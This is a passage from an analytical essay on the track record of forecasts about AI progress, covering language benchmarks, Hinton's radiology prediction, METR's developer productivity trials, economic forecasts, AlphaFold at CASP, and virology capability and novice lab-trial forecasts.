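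An outsider who asked even an honest, well-informed language researcher what the field thought would therefore have received a distorted answer. The panel's disputed scenario question depends on this ability to predict colleagues' opinions. AI researchers in general may also misjudge how much they disagree. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", although the forecasts were scattered over many decades.

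The NLP survey is also a rare record of what specialists believed just before scores jumped. Respondents split almost evenly on whether language models understand language and on whether solving the field's problems requires linguistic structure. Those who thought structure was necessary had a reason to expect less from large, general-purpose models. Weeks later Minerva set its MATH record, and the following year GPT-4 raised the MMLU record, which Steinhardt attributed mainly to scaling. These results don't prove that the doubters were wrong about language, because Michael and colleagues asked for opinions rather than dates. But language researchers clearly had no shared expectation of what was about to happen.

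### LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun is best known for his work on neural networks for images. In January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, however powerful the model became. He thought that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to need writing down.

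LeCun worked mainly on vision, although the laboratory he had founded at Meta did a great deal of language research. His claim was about what the methods of another subfield could never do. By the end of the year, people were putting his example to ChatGPT, which had learned from text and code, and it could answer correctly. Text evidently contains more information about pushing, carrying and falling than he had assumed.

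However, one correct answer is a weak test of his wider argument. The podcast had made the example and its solution public, so later models could have been trained on them. A model can also describe what happens to an object without being able to guide a robot's hand. Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so their successes no longer directly test a claim about text alone.

LeCun still holds that language models by themselves will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to found a company that works on "world models", systems meant to learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a scene will change. His prediction about the table failed within a year, but his broader view has no date or agreed test, and a model's skill at answering written questions cannot settle it.

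### Where caution has held up

Forecasters have sometimes expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts made between 2023 and 2025, finds that most of them overestimated what AI would be able to do in 2025. Its author points out that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most progress. Surveys and contests collect a number from every participant, so they also include people who expect little progress and would never have published a prediction.

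An older analysis of Metaculus forecasts, cited by Open Philanthropy, also found signs that forecasters had expected too much progress, but these signs were weak and inconclusive. The analysis covered 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021. Like the January 2022 count of survey milestones, it came shortly before the largest gains in language.

Sceptical forecasts are often difficult to score. In 2023 Jessica Taylor wrote that AI might well solve a particular prompt by 2025, but that "something nearby that's easy for humans" would probably remain unsolved. This reasonably describes how uneven these systems are, but it would be hard to disprove because a determined critic can nearly always find another failure nearby.

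A more definite cautious forecast had held up by the summer of 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* checks earlier predictions for that year, which set a low-end and a high-end task for AI. One high-end task was to write, from a single paragraph of instructions, an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play and the quality of *Counterfeit Monkey*. The author, who admires that game, judged that no system had managed it, and two AI models gave the same verdict. The judgement is partly a matter of taste, and the year was not over. But the task requires invention and consistency over many hours of material, which scores on short exam questions do not measure.

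One of the low-end tasks was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the gold-medal systems of 2025 had solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026, several systems scored 42 out of 42.

### The benchmarks in late 2026

MATH and MMLU are now of little use for comparing the best models. The top MATH score was close to 95% at the start of 2025, and leading models have scored around 90% on MMLU since 2024. Some MMLU questions have faulty answers in the key, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. A new forecast about either test would be easy to get right, and therefore almost useless for judging the forecaster.

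AI systems earned perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad in 2026, which leaves research as the only mathematical milestone from the 2016 survey still open to serious argument. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to produce publishable theorems around 2045. The organisers of any future survey will have to decide how much of the work a mathematician can do before the result no longer counts as the AI's.

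## How far a capability carries over, in image recognition, radiology and software work

Respondents in 2016 misjudged the Putnam competition partly because they didn't expect methods from language research to carry over to mathematics. Computer-vision researchers had faced a similar question a few years earlier, when they disagreed about whether neural networks, which could read handwritten digits, would ever work well on ordinary photographs.

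### Vision before and after 2012

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's top five guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted about 23.4% for 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3%. The next-best team's rate was 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

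Most image-recognition teams at the time chose by hand which features (edges, corners, textures) their programs should look for, and used machine learning only for the last step. A specialist who expected these methods to improve slowly was right. Progress in the field sped up because a different method overtook them. Hinton and his students, who used it, came from neural-network research, outside the mainstream of computer vision.

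In early 2012, Yann LeCun wrote to the organisers of a leading vision conference to withdraw a paper. He thought the reviewers had dismissed a system that learned its own features, despite its strong results on standard tests. The letter suggests what mainstream opinion was at the time, but one annoyed author's account is weak evidence of what a whole field believed, and it contains no forecast that anyone could score.

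Opinion changed within about a year, and most entrants in the 2013 contest used deep neural networks. At the workshop on the 2012 results, researchers had argued about how far the success would carry over to other tasks. Object detection is harder than labelling a whole photograph, because a program must find each object in a scene and mark where it is. In 2013, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether the success would carry over to detection. They took a network trained on ImageNet, trained it further on a much smaller set of detection examples, and beat the previous best detection score by more than 30%. The people who had doubted that the result would generalise worked in the subfield, and they were too cautious about object detection.

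### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton expected the success with photographs to carry over to medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now". Kawthalkar gives the full statement in *Should I have become a radiologist?*. In it, Hinton called it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, and he allowed ten years at most, or until November 2026.

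The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including the two other leading AI researchers sitting beside Hinton. Gans separates the statement into a prediction and a piece of advice. Hinton predicted that software would take over the reading of images, a subject on which he was an expert. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals work, how regulators behave and what radiologists do all day, which were questions well outside his field.

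### How well software reads scans

Even the narrower prediction is hard to score, because Hinton didn't say which kinds of scan he meant or how to measure "better". Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) reports that American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI by early 2026, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. But this count does not measure how accurate the devices are across a radiologist's whole range of work.

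Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Lohr that most of these tools look for one thing (*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, 2025). One program checks a chest scan for lung nodules and another for broken ribs. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, notes that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest share of a day's findings. He adds that for many conditions there aren't enough reliably labelled images to train a program.

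Álvaro Palazón, a hospital radiologist with training in AI interviewed for Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, says that on emergency images of the chest and bones the software is about as good as a general radiologist or an emergency doctor, but worse than a specialist in that type of image. It can mistake a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour, which can lead to unnecessary tests. This is one doctor's judgement, and his profession has an interest in the answer. Still, if software in 2026 only matches a generalist on common emergency images, Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong for radiology as a whole, though he may have been right about some individual findings.

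Radiologists would still be useful even if software were more accurate at detecting a finding. Assodigitale describes an example from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, in which software finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same nodule only 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.10). In practice, the same faint nodules are probably difficult for both, so the gain would be smaller. But a hospital that used only the software would still miss the nodules that only the radiologist would have found.

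### What happened to the job

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in an interview for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. American hospitals also ignored the advice about training and, according to Gans, offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

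The Mayo Clinic, which Lohr visited, increased its radiology staff by 55%, to more than 400, after Hinton's forecast. That growth was far above the national figure, so the clinic doesn't represent the profession as a whole. But it shows that a radiology department can use AI heavily and still add staff. The department has a 40-person AI team, and one of the team's programs measures the volume of a kidney instantly, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time.

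These figures don't isolate AI's effect on employment, because demand was rising as the population aged and more Americans gained health insurance. Without AI, hospitals might have needed even more radiologists. But Hinton's forecast was so extreme that the figures count against it even without a careful estimate of AI's effect. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, they would now face a much worse shortage.

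This is partly because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to the figures Gans cites. Radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors, teach, and decide which scan a patient needs. If software halved the time spent on diagnosis, each scan would require five-sixths as much work as before, and a hospital that performed 20% more scans would need the same number of radiologists. Even if software did all of the diagnosis, a hospital that performed 50% more scans would need as many radiologists as before, provided that the rest of their work grew in proportion.

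Law and insurance also slow the replacement of radiologists, in ways that tests of how accurately software reads images don't measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Gans adds that private insurers hesitate to cover fully automated diagnosis, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. A developer who retrains an approved program also needs a new approval.

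### Hinton's own explanations

In a 2025 email to Lohr, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about timing but not direction, and he now expected that within a few years a radiologist and AI together would interpret most medical images. This defends his prediction, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals had no clear reason to do so if software was going to take over only one part of the job.

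He conceded more in a June 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's opinion column *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), where he gave two reasons for his mistake. The first was that reading a scan is a large part of its cost, so faster reading makes scans cheaper and doctors order more of them. The second was that he "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do". He had based his idea of the profession on one former student, a doctor who disliked dealing with people and had found a job only interpreting scans.

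His account is unusually specific about how an out-of-field forecast went wrong. What Hinton knew about radiology came from a single case, and he didn't realise how untypical it was. He might have corrected this error by spending a day in a radiology department, but not by learning more about neural networks.

Gans and his co-authors, economists who were also outsiders to medicine, did look into what radiologists do before discussing Hinton's statement in their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the software's output and overruling it when necessary. Gans admits he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it, so the research seems to have changed his mind. The book's forecast was also safer than Hinton's because it left open whether radiologists or other specialists would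 fill the five roles, so it would have held even if the number of radiologists had fallen sharply.

People inside the profession doubted the forecast too. Matthew Callstrom, who heads radiology at the Mayo Clinic, told Lohr that his department had not expected AI to replace radiologists, because they knew how hard the work was. Kawthalkar, who was in his third year of training in 2016, ignored the warning and recalls that few radiologists took AI seriously. Both men were speaking long afterwards. If their colleagues did dismiss AI, they were right about their jobs but underestimated a technology that many of them now use daily.

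Gans thinks other jobs are probably safer from AI than people fear, because radiology looked like the easiest profession to replace and has not been harmed. But many jobs lack radiology's protections. No law requires a licensed person to approve advertising copy or a computer program, so employers in those fields could act on a gain in accuracy much sooner.

### A trial with experienced programmers

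Most AI researchers write code, so software work is close to their own experience. Several groups forecast the result of a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

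Before the coin toss, the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also described the trial in detail to economists and machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The table shows the forecasts and the result in minutes, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Number of people | Minutes with AI |
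|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 34 | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 54 | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 16 | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 16 | 80 |
| Measured result | 16 | 119 |

Developers, economists and machine-learning experts all expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown. The machine-learning experts' forecast was only one percentage point closer to the result than the economists', which suggests that knowledge of the models barely helped with this question. The developers, who knew the projects, came closer than either group.

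The developers could tell which tasks would take longer, and misjudged only how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. This resembles what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Practice did not correct the error, since the developers still believed after the trial that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

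Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. An expert who already knows how to fix a fault gains little from a suggestion but still has to read it.

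Earlier experiments had given forecasters good reason to expect a large benefit. In one, developers with AI finished a small web server 56% faster. But that task was self-contained, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict rules, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but usually left out documentation or important tests. Some of these attempts would pass an automatic test of whether the code works, but the project's maintainers would send them back.

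### Limits of the trial and its successor

The trial measured the effect of early-2025 AI tools on 16 developers who knew their projects very well. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. The developers also reported their own working times. The researchers examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the AI's unreliability, but had too few participants to measure how much each contributed.

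METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but later concluded that the results were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore left out the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful.

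METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven more people away. Measuring how long each task took had become harder too, because developers could work on one task while an AI agent worked on another.

The raw results lean towards a benefit. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because of the missing people and tasks, but calls its data very weak evidence of its size.

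METR later estimated that AI had sped up development at Anthropic, which also suggests that AI has become more useful to programmers. But the estimate covers one company with early access to the strongest models, so it can't replace a new trial on ordinary software projects.

The experts' forecast of a 38% or 39% saving looks less foolish now than it did in 2025. It was clearly wrong about the trial they were asked about, but it may have been only a year or two early about how much AI would help experienced programmers. Hinton says much the same about his prediction for image reading. Only measurements taken after a question resolves can show whether a forecaster was early about practical effects or wrong about them.

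### Economists and AI professionals on the wider economy

Saving time on one task does not by itself mean faster economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast both how fast AI would improve and how it would affect the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the organisers contacted completed it.

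It used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. On average, economists gave this a 14% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%, compared with 55% for superforecasters, so they were not unusually sceptical about a technology outside their field.

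Participants then forecast the economy twice, first based on everything they believed about AI, and again assuming the rapid scenario had come true. The "AI professionals" in the table are the company and policy staff combined.

| Group | Expected yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
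| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI professionals differ most in their forecasts of economic growth under rapid AI progress. An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing 5.3% doubles in about 13. Superforecasters are closer to the economists on growth, but they expect generative AI to assist 33% of American work hours in 2050 if progress is rapid, while economists expect 62% and AI professionals 60%.

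In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably, and the economists expect AI to follow a similar course. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Most of these reasons come from economic history and would apply to any powerful new technology. An AI professional might reply that no earlier technology could do research or improve itself. The forecasts can't settle this yet, because the first of them resolve in 2030.

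### Disagreement about the technology or about its effects

Cunningham argued in an earlier analysis that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, combined the distributions, and split the total variance into four parts, shown below for economic growth up to 2030.

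| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

In total, disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that disagreement is about AI's effects. The same is true for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about capability accounts for 0.2%.

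The capability share is tiny partly because economists expect even rapid progress to change growth only a little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose one economist says 6.7% and another says 20%, but both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to yearly growth, which is about what the median forecasts imply. Their overall growth forecasts will then differ by only 0.13 points. Disagreement about capability would matter a great deal in a group that expected explosive growth. If both economists thought rapid progress would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 2.7 points.

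The method also counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects. The organisers asked for full ranges of outcomes only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Yet the economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, with the middle half of their answers running from 16.8% to 60%. If two economists forecast different growth because one expects slow progress and the other moderate progress, the table shows them as disagreeing about growth within a single scenario.

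Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have read the scenarios differently, for instance by imagining fast progress in mental work and slow progress in robotics. Based on participants' written reasons, they argue that this had little effect. They also concede that their sample may lack the people in AI companies who expect the most extreme progress. Their conclusion therefore applies best to economists, who broadly agree that AI will improve but disagree about the effects. Better forecasts of test scores would do little to narrow the range of these economists' economic forecasts.

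### Underestimated scores and overestimated effects

Many of the benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low, while the forecasts for METR's trial were much too high. In the laboratory trial, virologists and superforecasters also expected more help from AI than it gave. These results might mean that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness, but they don't establish it.

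One plausible reason for such a pattern is that benchmark problems can be stated completely and marked automatically, and developers can train AI systems directly for them. Work also includes things like the unwritten rules of a software project or the phone call between a radiologist and a surgeon. A forecaster who knows only the test scores will miss these parts of the job and how much time they take.

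But the volunteers who underestimated progress on MATH in 2021 and the experts who overestimated AI's help to programmers in 2025 were different people forecasting different systems. By 2025, forecasters had seen several years of surprising progress and may have adjusted too far. A proper test would have the same people forecast both a benchmark score and a practical result in the same line of work.

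Hinton's forecast fits only half of the pattern. He overestimated the effect on radiologists' jobs, but he also expected software to read the full range of scans much sooner than it could. The forecast is famous because it was bold and clearly failed, and modest forecasts that come true rarely become famous.

Several benchmark results are also exceptions to the pattern. Participants in Epoch AI's survey overestimated how well AI would score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and forecasters in Steinhardt's contest slightly overestimated accuracy on altered images.

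The ImageNet network proved more widely useful than sceptical vision researchers had expected, as its success in object detection showed. Software work may turn out to be a similar case. In early 2025 the developers in METR's trial worked faster without AI, but within a year some of them were unwilling to work without it, even for $50 an hour. Their unwillingness doesn't prove that AI was saving them time, since they had been wrong about that before. But if it was, a forecaster who had taken the 2025 result as a lasting limit on AI's usefulness would have been too pessimistic.

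## Forecasts about biology, from protein structure to laboratory work

In 2018 a computational biologist published a dated forecast about the use of AI in his own field to predict the shapes of proteins, and two years later he assessed its accuracy. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment may take months or years, so biologists have tried for decades to predict the shape from the order.

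### A blind contest every two years

Researchers test predictions of protein structure at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and give entrants only the order of the amino acids. Entrants can't look up the answers or train a program on them, which makes CASP scores more trustworthy than scores on most public benchmarks.

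The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a prediction gets right. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who made the 2018 forecast, writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that a random guess scores about 20, a prediction with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape about 70. A prediction that scores above 90 also gets the small details right.

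For about ten years before 2012, the best scores for predicting the shapes of unfamiliar kinds of protein hardly changed. Researchers then learned to use clues from evolution. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across related species, they are probably close together in the folded shape. Scores began to rise in 2014 and rose clearly in 2016, when neural networks started to make better use of these clues. A forecast of "no change" would have been hard to improve on during the flat decade but badly wrong once scores began to rise.

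### The forecast of 2018

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018 with a program called AlphaFold, and won the hardest category by a wide margin. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), written just after the conference, records some of what specialists had expected. A few weeks before the results, the academic Jinbo Xu had posted a paper on predicting the distances between positions in a protein, whereas earlier programs had mostly predicted only whether two positions touched. Some specialists thought Xu's method would win. DeepMind seems to have had the same idea independently and taken it further, so these specialists were right about the Xu paper's central idea but wrong about which team would win. They gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be scored.

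AlQuraishi estimated that the best score had risen about 1.8 times as much as it usually did between contests. The runner-up, an academic group, had improved by almost exactly the usual amount.

He then projected that if scores kept rising at the new pace, the average would reach about 85 in two more contests, in 2022, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape would be solved. But he saw no real reason to expect this pace without new ideas. He thought some colleagues had left the conference too optimistic, because the field could get its initial boost from DeepMind's engineering only once. He also pointed out that laboratories weren't producing new protein structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more training data wouldn't help.

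This was an in-field forecast, since AlQuraishi was close to both the biology and the AI. In an interview for Software Engineering Daily's *Protein Deep Learning* (2019), he called himself a computational biologist with an interest in machine learning, and he had entered his own neural network in the 2018 contest. In July 2019 the machine-learning news site KDnuggets also put the wait at about four years, with the same target of 85, in *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019). The match is so close that the site probably took the figure from AlQuraishi, so the two forecasts are probably not independent agreement between two fields.

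### The result of 2020

DeepMind returned in 2020 with AlphaFold2, which gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The table compares its results with AlQuraishi's expectations. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of most atoms.

| What AlQuraishi expected in 2018 | Expected date | AlphaFold2 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shape right, with an average score of about 85 | 2022 | Median score of 92.4 |
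| Details right for most proteins, with scores above 90 | Late 2020s | About two-thirds of proteins above 90 |
| Median error of 4 ångströms | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms |

The share of proteins scoring above 90 comes from *DeepMind and CASP14*, published by the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr). Above that score, the differences between the predicted and experimental structures are about as large as the expected experimental error.

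Only the forecast of 85 appears in the 2018 essay. AlQuraishi recalled the other two in 2020, though not in a way that made him look good. When people on Twitter credited him with foreseeing the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not".

His forecast of 4 ångströms was about right for the next-best team, so he had predicted his academic colleagues well but underestimated DeepMind. A forecast of the best result has to allow for every competitor, and he had already seen what DeepMind could do. He underestimated it again in 2020, when he heard that it was about to declare the problem solved and guessed a median score of about 80. He learned the real figure a few days later.

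At CASP, specialists gained little from early access to unpublished results, the advantage that people who trust them point to. Research groups guarded their methods until each contest was over, so even specialists learned what their rivals could do only once every two years. DeepMind's own team didn't know in advance what would work best. Halfway through the 2018 contest, it discovered that a much simpler way of folding proteins worked just as well, and switched to it.

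AlQuraishi thinks his forecast failed because nobody knew how to solve the problem. He argues that experts can estimate how much work remains on an engineering problem because they know what it requires, whereas the missing idea in a scientific problem may take a year, a decade or a century to find. When he gave this explanation, he considered most of the remaining work on protein shapes to be engineering. If he is right, specialists' forecasts should improve once somebody has shown that a problem can be solved. He thought of this explanation after his forecast had failed, so the fair test is how accurate his later predictions were.

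### Reactions from outside the field

AlQuraishi called DeepMind a complete outsider with almost no experience of molecular science, but its team of about ten included expertise from outside machine learning. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, the paper by Senior, Evans and colleagues on the 2018 entry, lists among its authors David Jones, a biologist who had worked on protein structure for many years.

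The surviving comments on AlphaFold2 from AI researchers outside biology are mostly praise after the fact, which doesn't show whether they had expected it. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter about machine learning, mentions Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford among those who praised it. Comments from many experimental biologists don't show what they had expected either. Betts (2020), who signed as "an old protein crystallographer", responded on a mailing list with sensible questions rather than a forecast, asking whether the advance was really transformational and whether it worked for proteins in cell membranes.

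Judging from reactions on Twitter, AlQuraishi thought that the specialists whose own research AlphaFold2 had partly made obsolete were the most united in thinking it important, and that opinions were more mixed further from the field. Some outsiders suspected that the program had merely learned its training examples too closely. Specialists worried less about this because they knew how hard the organisers work to find proteins unlike any known ones. Forecasters need to know whether the last advance was real before they predict the next one. AlQuraishi's account is only an impression, but it suggests that subject knowledge can help people recognise an advance even when it did not help them predict it.

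### Protein complexes and new drugs

In December 2020 AlQuraishi predicted that going from single proteins to complexes, in which several proteins fit together, would be easier than solving single proteins had been. He expected DeepMind to try to predict how proteins bind to small molecules, which matters for most drugs, but thought it would almost certainly not solve the problem in full, because the data was worse and companies held much of it. He also doubted that DeepMind would make comparable progress within five years on predicting how a protein moves as it folds.

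These forecasts have held up much better than those of 2018. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in 2024, predicts the structures of complexes that proteins form with one another, with DNA and with small molecules, though less reliably for some combinations. At CASP16, also in 2024, programs built on AlphaFold predicted most single protein chains well, but antibody complexes and RNA structures were still difficult. The five years for folding movements ended in December 2025 without an advance on the scale of AlphaFold2. This record fits AlQuraishi's idea that specialists forecast better once the route is known, but most of the forecasts were so vague that they were easy to satisfy.

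Asked whether predicting protein structures would change drug discovery, he said it most likely would not in the short term. Finding a molecule that fits a protein is an early step, and most of the cost of a drug comes later, when researchers find out what the molecule does in a living body. AlphaFold2 also predicted the structures of proteins on their own, while chemists usually need the structure with the drug attached, often accurate to less than an ångström.

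Leaders of AI companies have made much bolder forecasts about medicine. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Both men have experience in biology, Amodei from his training in biophysics and Hassabis from running Isomorphic, but both also have a commercial interest in the subject.

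It is too early to judge either forecast by clinical progress. Amodei's five to ten years begin only when sufficiently powerful AI exists, and Hassabis's decade runs to about 2035. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, is one of the more advanced AI-designed drugs. It gave encouraging results in a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025. A drug at that stage still has to succeed in larger and longer trials, and many fail. Designing molecules faster does little to shorten those trials, so a forecaster who knows only how quickly the design programs improve is likely to expect new medicines too early.

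### A written test of virology

Most of the people in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk were further from AI than AlQuraishi, who built neural networks himself. According to the institute, its 46 experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. More than three-quarters had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

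One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

OpenAI's model matched the top team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median respondent had expected. The experts expected most of the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The survey's 22 superforecasters made the same kind of error, so a biologist's outlook cannot fully explain it.

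Some of this error probably came from misjudging what models could already do, rather than how quickly they would improve. Models reached the threshold within months of the survey, so the best ones must have been fairly close to it when people answered. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers compared models with the teams only after seeing how much importance the experts attached to this threshold. The respondents therefore seem to have had no current score to start from, whereas Steinhardt's MMLU forecast relied heavily on existing scores.

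The missed date matters because the same experts had estimated how much the result would raise the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, but raised the estimate for 2028 to 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different group for the laboratory trial, after o3 had passed the threshold, the median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. This may partly reflect who was surveyed, since superforecasters made up a larger share of the second group, but people may also overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds.

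Models continue to do well on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 52% for the model Beam, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Beam tied for third among 13 models. It answered only the questions without images, so its score isn't directly comparable with results on the full test.

### Forecasts of a trial with novices

A high score on written questions does not show whether a model can help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models. The participants worked without human guidance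 for eight weeks, and the main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict these two success rates. Hong and colleagues had made their own assumptions about the rates to decide how many participants they needed. The table lists the median forecasts, followed by those assumptions and the results.

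| Source of the figure | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' median forecasts amount to about 23 people succeeding with the internet alone and 31 with language models, and the superforecasters' to about six and 12. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The true numbers were five and four, so the superforecasters were close for the internet group but expected three times as many successes with language models as there were.

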